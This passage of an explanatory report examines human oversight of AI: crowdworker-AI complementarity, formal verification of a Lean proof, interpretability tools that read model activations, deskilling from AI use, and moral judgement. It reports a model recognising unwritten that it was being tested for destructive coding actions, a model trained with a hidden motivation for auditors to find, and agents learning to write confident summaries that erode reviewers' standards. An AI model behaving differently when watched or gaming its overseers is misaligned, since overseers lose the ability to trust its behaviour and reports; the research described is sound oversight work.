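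Better methods may also stop working as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but all four succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

### When AI help makes people repeat its mistakes

If AI systems tend to share mistakes, people can contribute by making different ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much this could add to AI oversight. They paid 416 online raters to judge 3,957 items from eight datasets, with questions that included whether an agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive and whether a factual claim was true. They took the most common answer among three raters as the committee's answer.

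Claude Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items and the human committees on 62.5%, but they were often right on different items:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 78.0% of the items (65.3% + 12.7%). Mistakes were more correlated between Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60) than between people and a model (0.41), so a person added more new information than a second model did.

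The researchers then tried giving the raters AI help. In one method, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with short reasons, in random order and without confidence levels. The committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong on its own, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on those it got right. The raters' answers had become more like Sonnet's, and they corrected fewer of its errors. As a result, even a perfect choice between the raters' answer and Sonnet's on each item would now reach only about 72% accuracy.

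The suggestions were meant to help people notice when the AI's top answer was wrong, but people rarely chose the right alternative. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a suggestion picked the right one.

In the other method, Gemini split each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini alone got wrong. In the dataset on cultural knowledge, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own. This is therefore a poor test of how well splitting could work if people judged the parts independently.

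Worryingly, when people judged detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the suggestions and to 84.9% with the subtasks. They became more accurate on safe plans, which suggests that the help made them more willing to call a plan safe.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so differences between the groups could explain part of the drop. On two datasets, the AI that helped people couldn't search the web, while the AI they were compared with could, so the help may have been worse there. The raters were crowdworkers, and specialists might be better at rejecting a wrong suggestion.

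Another approach is to leave people unassisted and have a computer choose between their answer and the AI's, usually by comparing how confident each is. The researchers tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairs. Even with whichever selection rule turned out best for each combination, the selected answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. Confidence wasn't a good enough guide to which answer was right. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

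A more promising idea is to give people evidence without the AI's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues in which fact-checkers relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the AI's conclusion. This approach might help people oversee unfamiliar work without copying the AI's conclusion.

### A proof too long to read

Mathematics offers a way to avoid relying on human judgement for most of the work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, ζ, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero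 has a real part of exactly one half:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half, but nobody had to. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check that the argument has no gaps. Unlike a human reader, the kernel isn't affected by persuasive writing or fatigue.

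People still had to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If somebody had defined ζ wrongly, Lean might have accepted a valid proof of something much easier. A formal statement already existed in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it as part of their work on the library in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Verifiers used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's version, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). They also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumption added.

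The verifiers also had to confirm that the checker itself was sound. Lean has had bugs, and a file could contain code designed to trick it. A member recalled in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that when someone proposed a system for verified Lean proofs, the community immediately found ways to cheat it. The verifiers used several checkers, some written in different programming languages, because different programs are unlikely to share a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The verifiers also ran the checks on an inert copy of the files so that malicious code in the originals couldn't interfere.

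The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the day after the announcement, but this didn't help people understand why the hypothesis is true. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge as saying of the code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The mathematician Michael Rubinstein soon posted a draft guide to the methods, and Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi, in *AI #196*. Mathematicians can already rely on the theorem, but they will need a readable account to use its ideas elsewhere.

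Few jobs meet these conditions. An accountant could state formally that every invoice must have exactly one entry and that the entries must add up to a given total, and a computer could check both. But it couldn't check whether a donor had authorised a payment unless someone first decided what counts as authorisation. Moral questions are even harder to state in a form that a computer could check.

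### Reading a model's internal activity

When nobody can fully check the work, an overseer can also look for signs of trouble in the system that produced it. Overseers can read the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

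Inside a model, words become long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns these numbers into readable text. Nobody has correct translations to train it on, so the researchers use a round trip:

activation → text → reconstructed activation

One copy of the model describes the activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. If the description leaves out something important, the numbers should be harder to rebuild.

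The tool's descriptions can suggest things that a model hasn't written down. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions indicated that Claude recognised the test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model can tell it is being tested.

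Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, then had AI auditors look for the motivation. With the tool, the auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, even without access to the training data that had caused the problem, compared with less than 3% without the tool.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. An overseer can catch that kind of error by looking at the text, but has no such record for checking a claim about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training does not explicitly reward the descriptions for being faithful. A description could therefore help to rebuild the numbers and still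 mislead a human reader. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool is also impractical to run on every part of a long transcript, because it generates hundreds of tokens, or pieces of words, for every activation it reads.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools of this kind on deployed models, but that they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks work, but this has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic about the original aim. His working hypothesis is that researchers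 can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, overseers might eventually study a model's mechanisms directly and depend less on an AI system's description of them.

But even a perfect account of a model's reasoning wouldn't prove that its answer was right. It would be most useful for catching deception, and many errors don't involve deception. For example, the agent that missed $23,500 in the law firm's accounts may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

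## Can people learn these skills, and does using AI wear them away?

Most ways of checking difficult AI work still depend on someone who knows the subject, such as the programmer who tells an AI critic that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out. People have to acquire that knowledge and keep it while AI does more of the work. Short lessons have changed how people use AI, but any improvement in their results has been small or doubtful. There is good evidence that people learn less when AI does a new task for them, and weaker evidence that experts lose skills when they use AI.

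### Short lessons for pupils

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a study of 116 pupils at a French school, most aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models work and go wrong, and pupils practised judging prompts and answers on unrelated topics. Two days later, they and a comparison group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out something important.

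Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, while the comparison group accepted 66.7%. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, against 28% for the others. Rewriting a good prompt also lowered workshop pupils' scores less. Pupils in the comparison group scored about four points out of 20 lower when they rewrote a good prompt than when they left it alone. The workshop group's final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, against 10.3 for the comparison group.

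The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed in science ability from the start. They also left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the test and 19 pupils who didn't finish it. Everyone had the chatbot during the test, so the higher scores don't show that the workshop pupils had learned more science. The two-day gap also gives little evidence of whether the habits last.

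A much shorter lesson seems to have backfired. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school to read either a brief description of ChatGPT or a longer text, which took about four minutes and also covered how it works, its limits and how to use it. The pupils then did eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong.

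Pupils who had read the longer text rejected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 44% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%. Taken at face value, these results mean the lesson raised f more than d in the override inequality. Rejecting a wrong answer also helped only if the pupil then found the right one. The pupils nevertheless felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

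Telling people to be suspicious has had similar results. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to lower it. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce over-reliance, but note that earlier work used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a language model.

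Higher scores on an AI literacy scale don't establish that people have learned these skills. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training scored higher on AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but not significantly higher on the two items about AI persuasion.

### Longer courses for doctors

Doctors have taken much longer courses, but the trials were not designed to measure the courses' effects. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a university talk, credits an AI literacy course with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. The figure seems to come from the trial by Qazi and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which all 60 doctors had training, according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. What appears to be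 the same trial's registration, Akhtar's *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (2025), specifies at least ten hours of training for every doctor. The 27.5 points therefore measure what access to ChatGPT added for trained doctors.

A second trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how well doctors resist an AI's errors. Sánchez reports that 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training worked through six cases. All of them could consult a language model's suggestions, but one group's suggestions had serious errors planted in three of the cases. That group did worse, by 14 percentage points according to KAUST. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course made the doctors harder to mislead.

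None of these trials followed people back to their ordinary work. A better test would randomly assign the training itself and, some months later, give people a mix of right and wrong AI work from their own jobs. Practice with feedback is also worth testing, as it may have helped the programmers in the silent-defect study.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Training would have to keep up with any skills people lose by using AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, when the concern was industrial plants and aircraft. Automation leaves operators the cases its designers could not automate, which are often the hardest. It also removes the routine work through which operators learned their job and stayed in practice. An operator might watch a plant run itself for months and then have to take over in an emergency. Mitchell and colleagues summarise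 the irony as automation leaving people least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

Aviation provides some support. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying practice predicted how well they flew a precision approach by hand better than total flying experience did. In another study, pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their hand control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. That is a bad sign for people who oversee AI, because their work is almost all thinking. But these studies are observational, and pilots who fly by hand more often may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

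### Losing a skill

People can lose a skill they had, or fail to learn one they otherwise would have. To show a loss, researchers need to measure how well experienced people work without AI, both before and after they start using it. To show that AI prevents learning, they need to compare beginners who learn with AI to beginners who learn without it.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). According to Sánchez, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Across 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn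 into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

The centres did not decide at random when to introduce AI or which patients had it. If doctors tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, for example, the other patients would have had fewer to find. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for several differences (odds ratio 0.69, where 1 means no change), but differences they didn't measure could still explain it. Even if AI caused the fall, doctors who were used to it might have looked less carefully without losing any ability.

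*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
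|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Six of the 13 doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might fade once doctors stop using AI. For their experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest lasting loss, but not with one as large as the Polish study's 0.69.

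The measures differed, however. The Norwegian figures leave out polyps under 5 mm, so they could miss a loss of skill at finding small growths. This matters because AI mostly helped doctors find small adenomas in one trial that Sánchez reviews. The less experienced doctors were also about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some damage from AI. Pedersen and colleagues make the same criticism of a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced.

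### Never gaining a skill

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence that AI can get in the way of learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. All of them knew Python, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

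The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where one of the researchers works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. People without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience, even though four of the 26 ran out of time on the second task. The gap was largest on debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

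The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what people would remember a few months later. The AI group also didn't lose any skill, since nobody knew Trio beforehand. But people who oversee AI often have to learn something new on the job, and this experiment suggests that finishing a task with AI is poor evidence that they have learned it.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a similar problem in a larger experiment, in which nearly a thousand high school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chat version did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A tutoring version, designed to give hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm in the exam. Both versions used the same model, so this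 is good evidence that the design of an AI system affects how much people learn from it.

Studies with weaker designs suggest the same. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the AI was removed. But people chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have already been struggling.

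*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a four-week study of how well people spot false claims. People were more accurate while talking to a chatbot, but their unaided accuracy declined over the four weeks. It fell by 7.7 percentage points from one session to the next when measured just after a conversation, and by 3.5 points when measured beforehand. Some of the decline may therefore have come from tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot rather than a lasting loss of skill.

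Nobody yet knows how much AI use is wearing away skills across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while AI companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tried to measure learning on a larger scale, using the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among most programmers, but not among those who had competed in elite contests. The records can't show whether AI caused the slower improvement.

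### Uses of AI that preserve learning

People in Shen and Tamkin's AI group used the assistant in very different ways. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the group into six patterns of use.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
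| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and were among the quickest. The two who generated code and then asked about it worked almost the same way as the four who handed everything over to the AI, but they spent a few more minutes and scored more than twice as high. These groups are tiny, and people picked their own way of working, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. To test whether the patterns themselves made the difference, an experiment would have to assign people to them.

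AI can also teach people by commenting on work they have already done. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that reviewed clinicians' decisions during real appointments and showed a red alert for serious problems. Over time, clinicians who received these alerts made fewer of the mistakes that would trigger one, even before the system gave any feedback. Because they still had the system, the study doesn't show how well they would have done if it were taken away. They might also have learned to write notes that avoided alerts.

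Many professionals believe that AI is teaching them new skills. In a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft (Choudhuri, 2026, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*), 37% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. Some of them have probably learned a lot, but doing the work with AI doesn't show that they could do it alone or tell when the AI has done it badly. Shen and Tamkin cite earlier research in which consultants did better at technical work with AI but couldn't sustain the improvement without it.

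### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent takes away people's opportunities to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build knowledge of the work. The overseer then understands less, relies more on shortcuts and approves more readily. Developers may treat these approvals as a sign of good work and train the agent on them. The agent could then learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of oversight worse. This resembles the judge hacking described earlier, except that the judge's standards are also falling.

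The evidence for this is indirect. Much of it concerns people who used AI or other automation to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who spent months overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues also draw on developers' own accounts of losing concentration. When a reviewer misses an error, it can be hard to tell whether their attention lapsed or their skill declined, but rest may restore only their attention.

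Shen and Tamkin's quiz results suggest a more moderate version of the claim, that oversight may preserve the skills it exercises and let the others fade. The gap between the groups was smallest on reading code, which people did with or without AI, and largest on debugging, which the AI group did less. Similarly, an accountant who traces a sample of entries back to the contracts every week practises a large part of her job, far more than one who clicks "approve" all day. If so, the way employers design the role can influence how much skill an overseer loses.

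Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent carries out a plan that the person has to follow as it happens, and that AI is changing too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that it will fail. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors worked to much the same standard with AI and then without it, which is a reason not to assume the worst.

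### Which remedies have researchers tested?

In their paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies but do not test them. Three are meant to keep people thinking and in practice: deliberate friction, regular work without AI, and rotation between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task.

Deliberate friction, such as asking reviewers what would change their mind, has the most experimental evidence of the three. The cognitive forcing experiments described earlier had mixed results. They measured whether people caught errors at the time, so they can't show whether friction preserves skill over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike the systems that protect them best.

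Regular unaided practice has a long history in other dangerous jobs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes two American rules. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year, which matters because hours of practice don't guarantee competence.

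These rules show that compulsory practice is feasible, but not how much practice an AI overseer would need. They also have to be enforced. In 2013, the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government inspectors found that the regulator had no process for ensuring that pilots kept up their manual skills, and was not well placed to know how often pilots used them.

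Rotating between work with and without AI may not be enough to protect people's skills. Doctors in the Polish study were in effect switching between colonoscopies with and without AI, and their unaided results still fell. A planned rotation might work better, since these doctors weren't switching to protect their skills and nothing suggests that they got feedback on what they had missed. If Pedersen and colleagues are right that the effect fades after AI is removed, longer spells without it may also work better than switching from one patient to the next.

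Employers could combine practice with errors planted in the AI's work, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. A reviewer who misses several might take a break or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that some ways of monitoring reviewers, such as timing their decisions, are workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance.

Whichever remedy an organisation chooses, it has to start before the skill is needed. Suppose a team loses 10% of its checking ability each quarter, and new training takes four quarters to have any effect. If the team needs one unit of ability throughout, it must begin with

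1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

because it will go through three rounds of loss before the training helps. In this example from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a team that waits until it has only just enough skill will fall short for most of the year.

### Which skills does an overseer still need?

People have happily given up many skills to machines, and keeping up the skills for every task that AI takes over would waste time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that human oversight needs deliberate investment in people's expertise, but that society also has to discuss which abilities are worth the time and money.

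Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because an AI query or a web search can easily correct a syntax error. They kept questions on debugging, reading code and understanding the main concepts, because people need these skills to see that AI-written code is wrong and to work out why. The group that used AI did worse on all three, so the objection that people are only losing obsolete skills doesn't hold for this experiment.

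It succeeds in other cases. An accountant no longer needs to add up columns by hand, since software does this reliably and a second program can check the total. She still needs to know that a zero balance can hide a misclassified cost, as it did in the law firm's books. An endoscopist who works with AI still has to recognise growths unaided, at least while the system misses some.

Some tasks are also worth keeping for beginners because of what they teach. An experienced programmer may never need to write routine code again, but beginners have often learned to debug by writing such code and getting it wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that simulations and designed exercises could replace the routine work, and that in medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has done better than traditional clinical training for some specific skills.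 Trainers would have to check whether the exercises cover enough of the unusual cases that come up in real work.

Programming contests suggest one way to check that beginners are learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* found that, among newer competitors who reached a leading university contest, those whose practice records showed a larger shift towards AI use tended to do better without it. This is probably because the qualifying rounds, which don't allow AI, had already removed people who used it as a substitute for practice. An employer could similarly let trainees use AI as much as they like, provided they regularly pass a test without it.

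How much skill people should keep also depends on what happens when the AI fails. If an invoicing agent breaks down, the company can often wait a day or two, but a doctor whose AI fails in the middle of a colonoscopy has to carry on without it.

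## Is embodied moral judgement a reliable check on AI?

Feeling seems to play a part in how people make moral judgements, but there is little evidence that it makes them more accurate than AI. Many people would put moral judgement high on the list of skills to keep because they expect a person to notice wrongs that a machine without a body or feelings would miss. Even where people are not more accurate, they may have a right to make certain decisions, or gain something from making them.

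### The case for embodied judgement

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area in the lower front of the brain. They scored adequately on standard tests of thinking but coped badly in social life. *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders* summarises his explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis. On this account, good and bad experiences leave bodily reactions, such as a faster heartbeat or slight sweating. When a similar choice comes up, the reaction returns and steers the person away from the bad option, especially when the outcome is uncertain. An accountant who feels uneasy about a payment before she can explain why may be getting such a signal. If good judgement depends on these signals, an AI system without them lacks something important.

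The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that beginners follow rules, but that with experience people mostly come to see directly what a situation calls for. He called this skilled coping. With his brother Stuart, he extended the idea to ethics, arguing that a morally mature person usually responds well to a friend's distress without working through principles, and that principles written down afterwards leave out much of what she responded to. Dreyfus was mainly criticising AI that ran on explicit rules. His argument applies less directly to language models, which learn from examples, though those examples are mostly text and images rather than years of dealing with people.

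The philosopher Shannon Vallor follows Aristotle in treating moral judgement as a skill people acquire by practising it in real situations. She warned in 2015 that handing moral tasks to machines could lead to "moral deskilling", similar to the loss of skill Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

Other defenders argue that a judge should have something at stake. The philosopher John Haugeland said the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". A person who makes a cruel decision may feel guilt, lose the respect of colleagues or one day face a similar decision about herself, which gives her reasons to take care. But courts also remove judges who stand to gain from a case. The argument therefore works only if the judge can understand the loss and has to answer for the decision, but doesn't profit from it.

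### Accuracy, standing and practice

These arguments support three different claims:

- Accuracy: people judge moral questions more correctly than AI systems do.
- Standing: only people have the right to make certain decisions, even if an AI system would make them more accurately.
- Practice: making moral judgements is valuable in itself, for the people who make them and for their communities.

Damasio and Dreyfus mainly support the claim about accuracy, and Vallor's argument also supports the claim about practice. Having something at stake could matter to both accuracy and standing.

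The override inequality implies that a person can be a useful check on an AI system without being more accurate than it, but only if she makes different mistakes and knows when to trust her own view.

### Does feeling improve judgement?

The best-known test of Damasio's hypothesis is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks and gradually learn that some decks lose money overall. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, patients with ventromedial damage reacted physically to wins and losses but didn't develop the slight sweating before a choice that would have helped them tell good decks from bad.

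Later evidence is weaker. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of .22 between this anticipatory sweating and success at the game, so sweating accounts for only about 5% (.22 squared) of the differences in players' success. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports several further tests that failed to support the hypothesis. It also describes an experiment by Fernie and Tunney in which people played well although their skin responses didn't differ between the decks at any stage.

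Critics add that players may work out which decks are better, and that the feeling may follow the choice instead of guiding it. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports defenders' reply that none of these objections is fatal and that other kinds of evidence support the hypothesis. Even if the defenders are right, the game is about a player's own winnings, and someone with a good instinct for those may not have one for what they owe to others.

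Research on moral dilemmas is more relevant. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reviews studies in which patients with ventromedial damage judged most dilemmas normally. But when saving several people meant killing someone by hand, the patients approved more often than other people did, decided faster and had weaker bodily reactions.

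It is not clear that feeling restrains people from doing terrible things for the greater good. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients of this kind were also unusually likely to turn down unfair offers of money, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region essential to memory. These patients showed more arousal than usual and were less willing to harm one person to save others.

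Feeling and moral judgement are evidently connected, but this doesn't show which patients judge better. That depends partly on whether it is right to kill one person to save several, and philosophers disagree about it. The most informative result is that patients with ventromedial damage tend to judge attempted or accidental harms mainly by their outcomes, ignoring intentions, which most people would call a mistake. Loss of feeling may not be the whole cause, because the same review suggests that these patients have trouble considering anything beyond what they currently perceive.

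### How consistent are human judges?

Nobody has an agreed answer key for moral questions, but inconsistency can reveal errors without one. Suppose two judges hear equivalent sets of cases, and one grants a share g₁ of the requests while the other grants g₂. They must disagree about at least the difference between those shares. If every case has one right answer, one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so

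average error rate of the two ≥ |g₁ − g₂| / 2

American asylum decisions show how large such differences can be. In San Francisco, one immigration judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases over about six years and another in 4.8%, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). In New York, the extremes were 92.4% and 2.6%. These raw figures exaggerate the inconsistency, because judges get different mixes of nationalities, detained applicants and applicants with lawyers.

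GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, tried to control statistically for such differences in cases from 2007 to 2014. It still estimated that a representative applicant's chance of asylum would vary by 38 percentage points between courts if she applied as a defence against deportation, and by 29 points if she came forward on her own. By the formula, a 38-point gap implies that the courts with the highest and lowest chances are wrong, on average, in at least 19% of such cases. The true figure could be lower if GAO's analysis missed differences in the strength of the claims, or higher if both courts make some of the same mistakes.

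The same judges can also decide very differently over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) followed 130 judges who decided cases in every fiscal year from 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of applications in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. During the last two of those years, 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned. The judges who remained may have had weaker cases or new policies to apply, but they may also have worried about losing their jobs, and having something at stake can make a judge easier to pressure.

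The most famous evidence against human judges is much less secure. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to 65% after a meal break. Many writers have concluded that hungry judges are harsh and that machines would be fairer because they don't get hungry.

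Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge whose decisions were never affected by hunger could produce much the same pattern. Favourable rulings took longer, at 7.4 minutes on average against 5.2 minutes for unfavourable ones. A judge who wants to finish before lunch will avoid starting a case that looks long. In Glöckner's simulation, 36% of all cases deserved a favourable ruling. With five minutes left, 12% of those cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the others. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that fit is therefore

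(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

The simulated judge decides every case correctly, yet her rulings seem to get harsher as lunch approaches. This explanation assumes she has some idea of how long the next case will take. Without that assumption, the original researchers' method of trimming their data still produced a drop in favourable rulings, but only a small one. Glöckner also mentions critics who found that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. The parole study is therefore poor evidence that hunger has a large effect, though it may still have some effect.

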